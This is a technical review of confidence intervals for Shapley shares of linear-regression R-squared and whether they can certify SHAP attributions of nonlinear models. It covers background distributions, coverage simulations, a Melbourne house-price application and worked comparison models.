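# Confidence intervals for Shapley R-squared shares and whether they can certify SHAP attributions of nonlinear models

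## The two kinds of attribution and what an interval can promise

Feature attribution divides a number from a statistical model among the model's input variables, called features in machine learning. A bank's model might turn an applicant's income, savings and loan size into a probability of default, and an attribution assigns part of that probability to each feature. Many methods do this with the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to value each player's position in a cooperative game.

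In linear regression, the Shapley formula can divide R-squared, the proportion of the variation in an outcome that the regression explains, into one share per feature. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, derived large-sample confidence intervals for these shares. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses the same formula to divide a single prediction of any model, including a neural network. Because SHAP divides a different quantity, the shared formula does not by itself show that the interval theory for R-squared shares can certify SHAP values.

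### Why a SHAP plot needs error bars

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe Alice, a loan applicant whom a neural network rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same network and application ranks savings status, checking account status and credit history highest. The two top-three lists share no features, so Alice cannot tell what to change before she applies again.

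Her case is extreme for its dataset, German Credit, where the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. With the same type of network, the leading feature was much less stable on a larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit, where it differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs.

An example in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how error bars can keep a reader from trusting an attribution with the wrong sign. The paper explains a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. With 100 randomly drawn comparison points, the attribution for the hour of the day was −10 rentals, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, it was about 3, with an interval from 0.0 to 5.1.

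### The Shapley formula and a game worked by hand

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the formula with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Let the employees arrive in a random order and credit each one with the change in profit at the moment of arrival. An employee's Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. Write v(S) for the profit when the group S is at work. The rule v is the value function, S is a coalition, and for d players the Shapley value of player i is

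φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, showed that three axioms determine the value uniquely. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, give the list in its common modern form, with four:

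- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its Shapley values.

The uniqueness starts only after somebody has chosen v. The axioms do not say which v to choose.

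Merrick and Taly have a hiring example small enough to do by hand. A moving company scores applicants on two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. The model's output is 1 (hire) for male good lifters and 0 for everybody else. Among the applicants, 10% are neither male nor good lifters, 40% are male but not good lifters, and 50% are both. Take a male good lifter, whose score is 1. SHAP treats the features as players, and fills in an absent feature with values from the applicant pool:

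- With neither feature fixed, the average score is 0.5.
- With only "male" fixed, the score is 1 whenever the borrowed lifting value is 1, which gives 0.5.
- With only "good lifter" fixed, the score is 1 whenever the borrowed sex is male, which gives 0.9.
- With both fixed, the score is 1.

If "male" joins first, it adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and if it joins second, it adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so its SHAP value is 0.05. "Good lifter" adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0.45. The two SHAP values add up to 0.5, the gap between this applicant's score and the average score.

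The model treats the two features alike and the applicant has a 1 on both, yet lifting gets nine times as much attribution as being male. Merrick and Taly find this unintuitive. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the same behaviour in a similar example, arguing that a value far from its average contributes more to an unusual output than a value close to it. Nine in ten applicants are male, so being male does little to set this applicant apart. The symmetry axiom still holds because it requires equal attributions only for features that are interchangeable in v, and these two are not.

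### What each attribution divides

For an R-squared share, v(S) is the R-squared of a linear regression refitted on only the features in S, and it is zero when S is empty. For a SHAP value, v(S) is the average output of one trained model f when the features in S keep their values from one input x and the others vary.

| | R-squared share | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One refitted regression per coalition | One trained model throughout |
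| Scope | The whole population or dataset | One input |
| Total of the values | R-squared of the full regression | The prediction at x minus the average prediction |
| Unit | Proportion of variance | The unit of the model's output |
| Sign | Zero or positive | Positive, negative or zero |

Fryer, Strumke and Nguyen (2021), in *Model independent feature attributions*, call scores of the refitted kind "between-model" and scores of the SHAP kind "within-model". Between-model scores show which features improve the fit, while within-model scores describe how a fitted model's output depends on its inputs. Whether a method refits the model is a separate choice from whether it explains a single prediction or the model's overall behavior. For example, Lundberg and Lee describe an older method that retrains the model on every coalition of features and compares the predictions at a single input, so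 it is both between-model and local.

The difference matters for intervals because an R-squared share depends on the joint distribution of the features and the outcome. Once a model f is trained, its SHAP values at an input x depend only on f, x and the distribution that supplies the absent features, not on the outcome.

### The background distribution

That distribution is called the background distribution, and in practice it is a table of data. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and for larger ones a single reference value or a summary by k-means, an algorithm that replaces the data with a few cluster centres. Such a summary changes the quantity being computed. Using a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues compared explanations from 100 background points with an explanation from the full training set. The top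 three features differed by more than a benchmark of randomly perturbed rankings in 6% of comparisons with randomly drawn points and in 89% with k-means. The k-means explanations nevertheless varied little from run to run, so stability across runs is poor evidence of accuracy.

How much the background affects SHAP values depends on the model. For an affine model, whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of feature j as wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), the weight times the feature's deviation from its background average. These values depend on the background only through the feature averages, while those of a nonlinear model can depend on every other aspect of the background as well.

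SHAP also requires a choice about how to draw the absent features from the background. The marginal version, which the hiring calculation used, draws them without regard to the fixed features' values. The conditional version draws them from cases that match those values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and offered the marginal version as an approximation for independent features.

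A feature can have a marginal SHAP value of zero and a nonzero conditional one. Suppose the moving company's model hires every man and no one else, so lifting ability doesn't affect the output. For the male good lifter, the marginal SHAP values are 0.10 for "male" and 0 for "good lifter". The conditional values are 0.05 each because every good lifter in the pool is male, so conditioning on "good lifter" raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Janzing and colleagues give a starker example in which two features are always equal and the model uses only one, but conditional SHAP gives each half the credit.

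They argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They ask what the program would output if somebody set some of its inputs by hand, and setting one input does not change the distribution of the others. On this view, correlations between features in the world do not matter, because the inputs cause the program's output. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the marginal version now dominates in recent work and in the most common software. Below, SHAP means marginal SHAP unless otherwise noted.

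The marginal version also has a drawback, because its SHAP values can depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. In the hiring calculation, the 0.9 came partly from scoring good lifters who are not male, and the pool contains no such person.

### Estimand, coverage and sample size

An interval's estimand is the quantity the analyst wants it to contain. For SHAP there are at least two candidates. Fixed-model SHAP takes the trained model as given. Population SHAP replaces the trained model with the true regression function, the average outcome for each combination of features, which analysts can only estimate. Whitehouse and colleagues write a value function for each, and the two differ only in which function is averaged. If the model fits poorly, an interval can contain the fixed-model value but lie far from the population value.

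Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a procedure's interval contains the estimand. Any single interval either contains the estimand or does not, and the analyst cannot tell which.

Merrick and Taly derive their interval from the fact that a marginal SHAP value is the average of the Shapley values computed against one background point at a time. Under the first hiring model, the male good lifter's two features get 0.5 each when the background point is an applicant who is neither male nor a good lifter. When it is a male applicant who lifts badly, "good lifter" gets 1 and "male" gets 0, and when it is another male good lifter, both get 0. Weighting these cases by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 recovers the SHAP values of 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter". When the background points are drawn independently, the usual 95% interval for such an average is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard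 errors.

That interval is asymptotic, meaning its coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows but is not guaranteed at any particular size. In the hiring example, the value for "male" is 0.5 against one background point in ten and 0 against the rest. A sample of ten background rows has a 35% chance of containing none of those rare points. Every draw is then 0, so the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which misses the true value of 0.05. The actual coverage of this "95%" interval is about 65% with ten rows and about 93% with 100.

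A finite-sample interval has its stated coverage at the actual sample size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities with known limits, is one way to get such an interval here. The model's score lies between 0 and 1, so each single-point value lies between −1 and 1, and the inequality gives an interval with at least 95% coverage for any number of rows. But the value in question is 0.05, and with 100 rows this interval extends about 0.27 to either side of the estimate, compared with roughly 0.03 for the asymptotic interval.

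### Four sources of error in a reported SHAP value

One source of error is the sampling of coalitions. A model with d features has 2ᵈ coalitions, and when there are too many to evaluate, software evaluates a random selection. Hwang and colleagues allowed 1,024 evaluations per explanation. That covers every coalition of the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, so the disagreement about the leading feature there must come largely from elsewhere. German Credit has sixteen features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, far more than 1,024 evaluations can cover. More evaluations reduce this sampling error. The SHAP software can also add a systematic error, because its Kernel SHAP routine, which works on any model, by default uses a regularised regression to select ten top features.

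Sampling the background also adds error, as in the bicycle example. Merrick and Taly's method can account for both this error and the error from sampling feature orders in a single interval, provided the two samples are independent.

SHAP values also depend on the training sample, since a different sample from the same population would have produced a different model. This variation may be the largest source of error for population SHAP, though it does not count as error for fixed-model SHAP. Hwang and colleagues give a partial indication of its size by retraining models on the same data with new random seeds. On German Credit (790 training cases) and a diabetes dataset (313), retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On two datasets with about 36,000 training cases, the reverse was true. Because the data stayed the same, these results leave out the variation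 that a new training sample would add.

The choice of model and background is a different kind of problem, because no amount of data can settle it. Merrick and Taly explained why a model had rejected a high-income borrower with a default score of 0.28. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 relative to all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 relative to accepted applicants only. The 95% intervals extended at most 0.0007 to either side in both analyses. Both sets of attributions are precise, but a borrower who wants to know what separated her from accepted applicants needs the second.

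### Three meanings of "certify"

Certifying a SHAP value can mean attaching an interval with stated coverage. This is a statistical guarantee about a specified estimand. It relies on assumptions about how the data arose and allows the interval to miss the estimand at a known rate.

It can also mean proving that, for a given network, input and background, the exact SHAP value lies between two limits. Such a proof has no failure rate and doesn't rely on repeated samples. The four-line hiring calculation is a proof of this kind in which the two limits are equal. With hundreds of features, there are too many coalitions to list, so a proof has to exploit the structure of the model. The proof takes the network as given, so it establishes nothing about the training data.

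People who ask for a certificate often want a guarantee that the number answers their question about the model, which an interval does not provide. They may want to know, for example, whether the model uses a certain feature. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature with no effect on the output always gets a marginal SHAP value of zero. But a feature that does affect the output can also get zero, and their bicycle model comes close to an example. On the full test set, the hour of the day got only about 3 rentals on a prediction of 210. Yet against more than 60% of the individual background points, the hour had the largest absolute attribution of any feature. Large positive and negative values had cancelled in the average. A bigger background sample would narrow the interval around 3, but a reader could still wrongly conclude that the hour was unimportant.

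## The confidence interval for linear R-squared shares

Statisticians divided R-squared among features for decades before SHAP existed, mostly without reporting the sampling error of the shares. If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's share is its squared correlation with the outcome, and the shares add up to R-squared. Correlated features partly explain the same variation, though, and the regression output does not determine how to divide the overlap among them.

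### The route to the Shapley division

Grömping reviewed the competing proposals for dividing R-squared among features in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007). In 1960 Hoffman suggested multiplying each feature's standardized regression coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. The products add up to R-squared, but some can be negative, so most later authors rejected the method. In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging each feature's addition to R-squared over all orders of entry. This method, which statisticians call LMG, is the Shapley value, although its original justification was ad hoc. Chevan and Sutherland generalized it in 1991, and a year later Stufken pointed out that their version was equivalent to the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin nevertheless reinvented LMG in 2001, this time from game theory.

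With two features, whose correlations with the outcome are r₁ and r₂, feature 1 adds r₁² to R-squared if it enters first and R² − r₂² if it enters second. Its share is the average of the two, ½(r₁² + R² − r₂²).

Suppose the outcome depends only on feature 2, with r₂ = 0.6, and feature 1 has a correlation of 0.5 with feature 2. Then r₁ is 0.3, and feature 1 has a coefficient of zero once feature 2 is in the regression. Feature 1 still gets ½(0.09 + 0.36 − 0.36) = 0.045, an eighth of the total R-squared of 0.36. Feldman considered such a feature spurious and designed a weighted average over orders that gives it nothing. Grömping defends the nonzero share because feature 1 may influence the outcome through feature 2, and a share of zero would hide that influence. Zero looks right if feature 2 causes feature 1 instead, but the same regression is compatible with both causal structures.

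Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, use axioms to justify the Shapley division. Besides efficiency and symmetry, they require monotonicity: if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one dataset as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. A theorem by Young shows that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Grömping (2015), however, concluded in *Variable importance in regression models* that importance measures still lacked a convincing theoretical basis. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, report that a substantial part of the literature nonetheless uses Shapley values, explicitly or implicitly, to divide a measure of fit.

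### Error bars from resampling

Huettner and Sunder noted that the decomposition comes without standard errors, and used the bootstrap. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed rows, with replacement, and recomputes the shares. After many repetitions, the middle 90% or 95% of the results form a percentile interval.

They regressed the log wages of 850 German men on education, experience and other features, and the R-squared was 0.501. Schooling, a cognitive test score and the interaction between the two accounted for a third of the R-squared. The 90% confidence interval for this group of features ran from 14% to 20% of the variance in log wages and did not overlap with any other group's interval. Computing the shares took 0.4 seconds, and the 5,000 bootstrap repetitions took about 26 minutes.

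Grömping's R package relaimpo also provides bootstrap intervals. Their manual page, R Documentation's *Functions to Bootstrap Relative Importance Metrics*, warns that they should be used for exploratory purposes only. In limited simulations, percentile intervals missed the true value up to twice as often as they should, so coverage of a 95% interval could be as low as 90%.

### From correlations to a formula

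Fryer and colleagues (2020) were the first to derive the large-sample distribution of the shares, which gives a confidence interval without resampling. They mainly use the delta method, a standard way to get a normal approximation for a function of an estimate that is itself approximately normal around its true value. Over a short enough range, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, and a straight-line function of a normal quantity is also normal. The standard error of the function is the standard error of the estimate times the slope of the line.

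For example, a correlation of 0.6 in a sample of 400 from a normal distribution has a large-sample standard error of (1 − 0.6²)/√400 = 0.032. The slope of x² at x = 0.6 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the squared correlation, 0.36, has a standard error of 1.2 × 0.032, or about 0.038. When a function depends on several estimates, the calculation uses one slope for each estimate and the covariances among the estimates.

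Fryer and colleagues apply this reasoning in a chain that starts from the correlations among the outcome and the d features:

1. In large samples, the sample correlations are jointly normal around the true ones. If the data have an elliptical distribution (defined below), the covariances of the sample correlations depend only on the true correlations and on a single number, κ. This number measures how heavy the tails of the distribution are, and equals 1 for normal data.
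2. The correlations within any group of variables form a matrix, whose determinant is 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and 0 if one of them is an exact linear function of the others. A determinant is a sum of products of the matrix's entries, hence a smooth function of them, so the delta method makes the determinants jointly normal as well.
3. The R-squared of a coalition S is one minus a ratio of two determinants: that of the matrix for S and the outcome together, divided by that of the matrix for S alone. A second use of the delta method shows that the R-squared values of all coalitions are jointly normal. If the true value for one coalition is ρ², the variance of its sample R-squared is approximately 4κρ²(1 − ρ²)²/n, where n is the number of observations.
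4. A share is a weighted sum of these R-squared values, with the weights of the Shapley formula. A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is normal, and its variance follows from the weights and the covariances between coalitions.

The first step comes from a 1984 result by Steiger and Browne. For the next two steps, Fryer and colleagues extended Hedges and Olkin's 1983 work for normal data and corrected typographical errors in it.

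Write Vⱼ for the sample share of feature j, and aⱼₖ/n for the estimated covariance between the shares of features j and k. The 95% interval for the true share is

Vⱼ ± 1.96 × √(aⱼⱼ / n).

To test whether two features have equal shares, the analyst compares

z = (Vⱼ − Vₖ) / √[(aⱼⱼ + aₖₖ − 2aⱼₖ) / n]

with the standard normal distribution, so that an absolute value above 1.96 rejects equality at the 5% level. The covariance term is necessary because both shares come from the same data.

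Suppose that in a sample of 400 normally distributed observations, the outcome has a correlation of 0.6 with feature 1 and 0.4 with feature 2, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The determinant of the correlation matrix is 0.47 for all three variables and 0.75 for the two features alone, so R-squared is 1 − 0.47/0.75 = 0.373. The Shapley shares are 0.287 for feature 1 and 0.087 for feature 2.

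The slopes of feature 1's share with respect to the three correlations are 1.13, −0.27 and −0.07. Combining them with the covariances of the correlations gives a standard error of 0.033 and an interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The interval for feature 2's share is 0.05 to 0.13. The difference between the shares is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.040, so z is about 5. If the data had heavier tails, with κ = 2, every standard error would be √2 times as large.

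### What the theorem assumes

The observations must be independent draws from one joint distribution of the outcome and the features, and that distribution must be elliptical. An elliptical distribution is a stretched and rotated version of one that looks the same in every direction, so its contours are ellipses. The multivariate normal and the heavier-tailed multivariate t are both elliptical.

This is a strong assumption. In an elliptical distribution, the average outcome is an exactly linear function of the features, so the assumption fails if the relationship is curved. It also fails if any feature is yes-or-no. Fryer and colleagues note that their result also holds for a wider "pseudo-elliptical" class, which includes some asymmetric distributions.

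Fryer and colleagues also mention a version that requires only finite fourth moments, which are averages of products of four variables. It replaces κ with estimates of all these moments. There are 210 of them for six features and an outcome, and 10,626 for 20 features. (The paper's count of 35 for six features leaves out products that repeat a variable.) Estimates of fourth moments are noisy because a few extreme observations can dominate them. Fryer and colleagues consider this version useful only when there are few features.

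Computing time also limits the method. A share requires the R-squared of all 2ᵈ coalitions, and each sum in the theorem's variance formula runs over pairs of coalitions, about 262,000 pairs for ten features and 275 billion for 20. Fryer and colleagues therefore expect the bootstrap to catch up in speed as features are added. An analyst could avoid the sums over pairs by computing the slope of the share with respect to each correlation directly, as in the two-feature example, but would still need the R-squared of all 2ᵈ coalitions.

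*Efficient Shapley performance attribution for least-squares regression* (Bell, Devanathan and Boyd, 2024) puts the practical limit for exact shares at around ten features. Beyond that, they average over a sample of feature orders, which adds an error that the interval formula leaves out. They also divide the R-squared measured on held-out test data. An extra feature can lower this R-squared, so a share can be negative, and in their small example three features get 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. The theorem covers shares of the ordinary R-squared, which are never negative.

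### Coverage in simulated data

Fryer and colleagues checked the interval on simulated data with three features. In their first study, the data were normally distributed, and every pair of variables, whether two features or a feature and the outcome, had the same correlation c. They tried seven values of c from 0 to 0.99 and 30 sample sizes from 5 to 2,000. For each combination, they simulated 1,000 samples and estimated how often the 95% interval covered the first feature's share. They did the same for a percentile bootstrap interval with 1,000 resamples.

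A second study uses a multivariate t distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, and a third uses normal data with correlations drawn at random for each sample. None of the three studies uses data that violate the elliptical assumption. The second hardly tests heavy tails either, since κ is only 1.02 at 100 degrees of freedom.

The formula's estimated coverage was above 0.85 in every setting with at least ten observations. An interval with 85% coverage misses the true value three times as often as a 95% interval should. Coverage stayed above 0.90 when c was at least 0.3 and there were more than 100 observations.

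With ten observations, three normally distributed features unrelated to the outcome produce an average R-squared of 3/9, or 0.33. An interval centred on such an inflated estimate must be wide to cover the true share, so coverage at this sample size needs to be read together with the interval's width.

In samples of up to 50, the formula usually had better coverage than the bootstrap, often with slightly narrower intervals. With 100 or more observations, the two performed similarly for c above 0.3, but the bootstrap's coverage approached 95% faster for c of 0.2 or less. The average widths never differed by more than 0.07. With three features, the formula was also faster and used less memory, and both advantages grew with the sample size. Fryer and colleagues recommend the formula when computing time matters, when there are 50 observations or fewer, or when the correlations with the outcome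 are more than 0.2 away from 0.5.

### Why a share of zero breaks the interval

At c = 0, the features explain nothing and every true share is zero. In the first two studies, the formula's interval contained zero in almost every sample once there were more than ten observations, but the bootstrap interval never contained zero.

The bootstrap fails because sample shares cannot be negative. Adding a feature to a regression never lowers R-squared in the data used for the fit, and chance nearly always raises it a little. Every resample therefore produces a share above zero, so the interval containing the middle 95% of these shares excludes zero. A larger sample moves the interval closer to zero, but the interval still excludes it.

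The formula fails when the true share is zero. Zero is the lowest value a share can take, so the share, as a smooth function of the correlations, has all its slopes equal to zero there. The delta method then gives a variance of zero, and the normal approximation does not hold. *Asymptotic confidence interval for R2 in multiple linear regression* (Dedecker, Guedj and Taupin, 2024) proves the corresponding fact for R-squared itself. When the true R-squared is zero, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, and its limiting distribution is not normal.

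The almost perfect coverage is thus an accident of plugging in estimated slopes. With a single feature, the share is r² and its estimated standard error is about 2|r|/√n. The interval excludes zero only if r² exceeds 1.96 × 2|r|/√n, that is, if |r|√n exceeds 3.92. If the true correlation is zero, r√n is approximately standard normal, so |r|√n exceeds 3.92 in about one sample in 11,000.

The threshold for excluding zero is 3.92 for this interval but only 1.96 for an ordinary test of a correlation, so a share's interval can include zero even when the feature is clearly related to the outcome. Testing the feature's correlation with the outcome is a better way to find out whether its share is above zero. If that correlation is not zero, the feature adds to R-squared when it enters first, so its share must be positive.

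Small but nonzero shares have the opposite problem. For a single feature with a true correlation of 0.1, the same approximation shows the interval's coverage falling from about 96% with 25 observations to 86% with 200, then rising to 91% with 1,000. Fryer and colleagues found a similar dip in their simulations at c = 0.1, for samples between 100 and 1,000. With three features, each true share in that setting is only 0.008.

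In their third study, the random correlations at c = 0 are close to zero but not exactly zero, so the true shares are slightly positive. The bootstrap did comparatively well in this case when samples were large.

### House prices in Melbourne

Fryer and colleagues applied the interval to 5,110 house sales in Melbourne between 1 February and 1 April in 2019 and 2020. The 2020 period covered the first weeks of concern about Covid. They split the sales by year and by whether the house was within 25 km of the central business district, giving four subgroups of 953 to 1,824 sales. In each subgroup they regressed price on six features: distance to the centre, land size, distance to the nearest school, distance to the nearest station, the number of images in the advertisement, and a count of bedrooms, bathrooms and car ports. R-squared was 0.37 in three subgroups and 0.39 in the other.

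In 2019, distance to the centre had a share of 0.19 among houses near the city and 0.03 among those farther out. For the farther houses, the share of the room count fell from 0.19 in 2019 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.23) to 0.12 in 2020 (0.09 to 0.16). The two years contain different sales, so their errors are independent under the theorem's assumptions. The rounded figures then give a z of about 2.6 for the difference, which chance alone would not easily produce, even though the two intervals overlap slightly.

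Fryer and colleagues first guessed that buyers with near-city tastes had been in a hurry and bought farther out. The sales counts did not support this, since the ratio of near to far sales rose from 1.26 to 1.61. Fryer and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory and do not settle on a cause.

Distance to the nearest school had an estimated share of 0.00 in all four subgroups, and the widest of its intervals ran from −0.01 to 0.01. Fryer and colleagues report that this share did not differ significantly from zero. However, the formula's justification fails at zero, the lower boundary for a share, and half of the interval lies below that boundary. Even so, if distance to a school explained a tenth of the variation in prices, samples this large would very probably have shown it.

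The data in this application also may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Houses in the same street tend to have similar prices for reasons that the six features miss, so the sales are unlikely to be independent. To bring the data closer to an elliptical distribution, Fryer and colleagues applied a Yeo-Johnson transformation, which reduces skewness, separately in each subgroup. The shares therefore divide the variance of transformed prices, and the transformation may differ between 2019 and 2020. The intervals do not account for the transformation or for any dependence between sales.

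### An interval for R-squared without the elliptical assumption

Dedecker and colleagues show that the confidence interval does not require elliptical data, at least for the total R-squared. They write R-squared as a sum with one term per feature, which is the feature's coefficient in the full regression times the slope from a reverse regression, where the outcome predicts that feature. By the central limit theorem, the estimated coefficients and slopes are jointly normal in large samples, and their covariances are estimated from the residuals. The delta method then gives the interval for the sum.

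The proof requires independent observations, finite fourth moments, no feature that is an exact linear function of the others, and a limiting variance above zero. The relationship between the features and the outcome can be nonlinear, in which case the interval covers the R-squared of the best linear prediction.

They compared this interval with an existing one that assumes normal data, using 3,000 simulated samples per setting. With 1,000 observations, the two 95% intervals had the following coverage:

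| Simulated data | Dedecker and colleagues | Interval assuming normality |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Error variance depends on a feature | 94.6% | 88.7% |
| Outcome is a count (Poisson) | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| Outcome depends on X², regression uses X and its absolute value | 94.7% | 87.8% |
| Outcome depends on X², regression uses X and X² | 94.2% | 74.6% |

The coverage of the interval that assumes normality does not improve with more data. In the last setting, it was already 75% with 200 observations. The interval for R-squared shares allows for heavy tails through κ, so its coverage may differ from these figures. But X and X² cannot have an elliptical joint distribution, so the elliptical theorem does not guarantee the interval's coverage in that setting.

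Extending this approach to shares takes more than an interval for the total, because even with two features a share combines three R-squared values, and its standard error depends on the covariances between their errors. Dedecker and colleagues derive the joint distribution for regressions on one feature at a time, but not for all coalitions. They remark that model-free intervals for LMG shares "would be interesting". The fourth-moment version that Fryer and colleagues mention would in principle provide such intervals, but the simulations and the Melbourne intervals all rely on κ.

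## A worked comparison of R-squared shares and SHAP values

If every assumption behind the interval for an R-squared share holds, the interval could also certify SHAP values, provided a formula converts one into the other. Four small models show when such a formula exists and what makes it fail. Their numbers were calculated here from the definitions unless a source is named.

In each model, the outcome is Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of the features. SHAP explains the true function f, and the background is the whole population. Fixed-model SHAP and population SHAP are therefore the same, so neither a poor fit nor a small background sample can cause a mismatch.

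A share describes a population and a SHAP value describes one input, so comparing them requires an average over inputs. Shapley values average to zero over the data (*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, 2019), so we average their squares. This mean squared SHAP is in the same units as a variance, and its natural counterpart is the share multiplied by Var(Y), the amount of the outcome's variance that the share represents.

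### An affine model with independent features

Let f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d. If the features in S keep their values and the others come from the background, the average output is

v(S) = b₀ + Σ over i in S of bᵢxᵢ + Σ over i not in S of bᵢE[Xᵢ].

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are correlated, so v depends on the background data only through the feature means. When feature j joins a coalition, bⱼxⱼ replaces bⱼE[Xⱼ], and v changes by bⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) whichever features are already there. This change is the same in every order, so it is the SHAP value of feature j.

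Lundberg and Lee state the formula for independent features, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it for conditional SHAP under the same assumption. The argument above shows that the formula holds for marginal SHAP without independence. The same argument implies that a single row of feature averages can replace a background table of any size without changing any SHAP value of an affine model.

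The R-squared shares do need the features to be uncorrelated. In that case, leaving one feature out of the regression does not change the coefficients of the others, and feature j adds bⱼ²Var(Xⱼ)/Var(Y) to R-squared at whatever point it enters. This is its share, a result that Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give in unnormalized form. Squaring the SHAP value and averaging over the population leads to the same variance:

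E[φⱼ(X)²] = bⱼ²Var(Xⱼ) = share of j × Var(Y).

For example, let Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 5. Then Var(Y) is 10, the R-squared shares of X₁ and X₂ are 0.4 and 0.1, and their mean squared SHAP values are 4 and 1. If a 95% interval for the first share ran from 0.35 to 0.45, the interval for the first feature's mean squared SHAP value would run from 3.5 to 4.5. This assumes that Var(Y) is known. An analyst who estimates it from the same data also has to account for the error in that estimate.

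The interval therefore transfers in this example, but only to the average. The first feature's SHAP value is 4 at x₁ = 2, zero at x₁ = 0 and −2 at x₁ = −1, while its share is 0.4 in all three cases. If the coefficient were −2 instead of 2, the nonzero SHAP values would change sign and the share would stay the same. An analyst who knows that the model is affine can more directly get an interval for the SHAP value at a given input by multiplying an ordinary confidence interval for the coefficient by the feature's value minus its known mean.

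The choice of average also matters. Whitehouse and colleagues name mean absolute SHAP and mean squared SHAP as the two most common global scores. In the example, mean absolute SHAP for the first feature is about 1.6 if X₁ is normal, but exactly 2 if X₁ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The share is 0.4 in both cases, so an analyst cannot calculate mean absolute SHAP from it without also knowing the shape of the feature's distribution.

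### A correlated feature that the model ignores

Now let Y = X₁ + noise. The features X₁ and X₂ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the noise is normal with variance 1. X₂ has no role in producing Y.

A regression on X₁ alone has an R-squared of 0.5, since X₁ accounts for one of the two units of variance. A regression on X₂ alone has an R-squared of 0.8²/2 = 0.32, and a regression on both has 0.5. X₂ therefore adds 0.32 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its share is the average, 0.16. X₁ gets the remaining 0.34. Owen and Prieur give the general result that a feature absent from f gets ρ²/2 of the variance of f when its correlation with the one active feature is ρ.

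In a sample of 1,000 observations whose correlations equal the true ones, the share of X₂ is half the R-squared of X₂ alone plus half of what X₂ adds after X₁. The second term contributes almost nothing to the standard error, because the true addition is zero and zero is its minimum. The variance formula of Fryer and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.0243 for the R-squared of X₂ alone, which is 0.32. The standard error of the share is about half that, 0.0122, so its 95% interval runs from 0.136 to 0.184.

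The SHAP value of X₂ is zero at every input, because f(x) = x₁ does not contain x₂. The data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the interval is a good one for the share, which is about 13 standard errors above zero. With 100,000 observations the interval would narrow to 0.158–0.162, and the SHAP value would still be zero. In an ordinary random sample of 1,000, the correlations would differ slightly from the true ones, so a fitted regression would give X₂ a small coefficient, with a standard error of about 0.05. The fitted model's SHAP values for X₂ would then differ slightly from zero and shrink toward it as the sample grew.

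The mismatch arises because, when X₁ is absent, the R-squared calculation fits a new regression that uses X₂ as a proxy for X₁, with a slope of 0.8, while SHAP still uses f.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) consider perfectly correlated features in *Feature Importance*. In one case, d features are always equal, and all but the first have the same nonzero coefficient γ. The first feature has no functional relationship with the outcome, yet the Shapley division credits it with as much explained variance as any other. (For features with variance 1, the paper gives this amount as γ²d², which is more than the whole explained variance, γ²(d − 1)². An equal division gives γ²(d − 1)²/d.) In another case, only the first feature has an effect, and its credit shrinks towards zero as more copies of it are added to the regression. Marginal SHAP would give it the full effect however many copies there were.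 Correlation can therefore make a feature's R-squared share too large or too small as a guide to its SHAP values.

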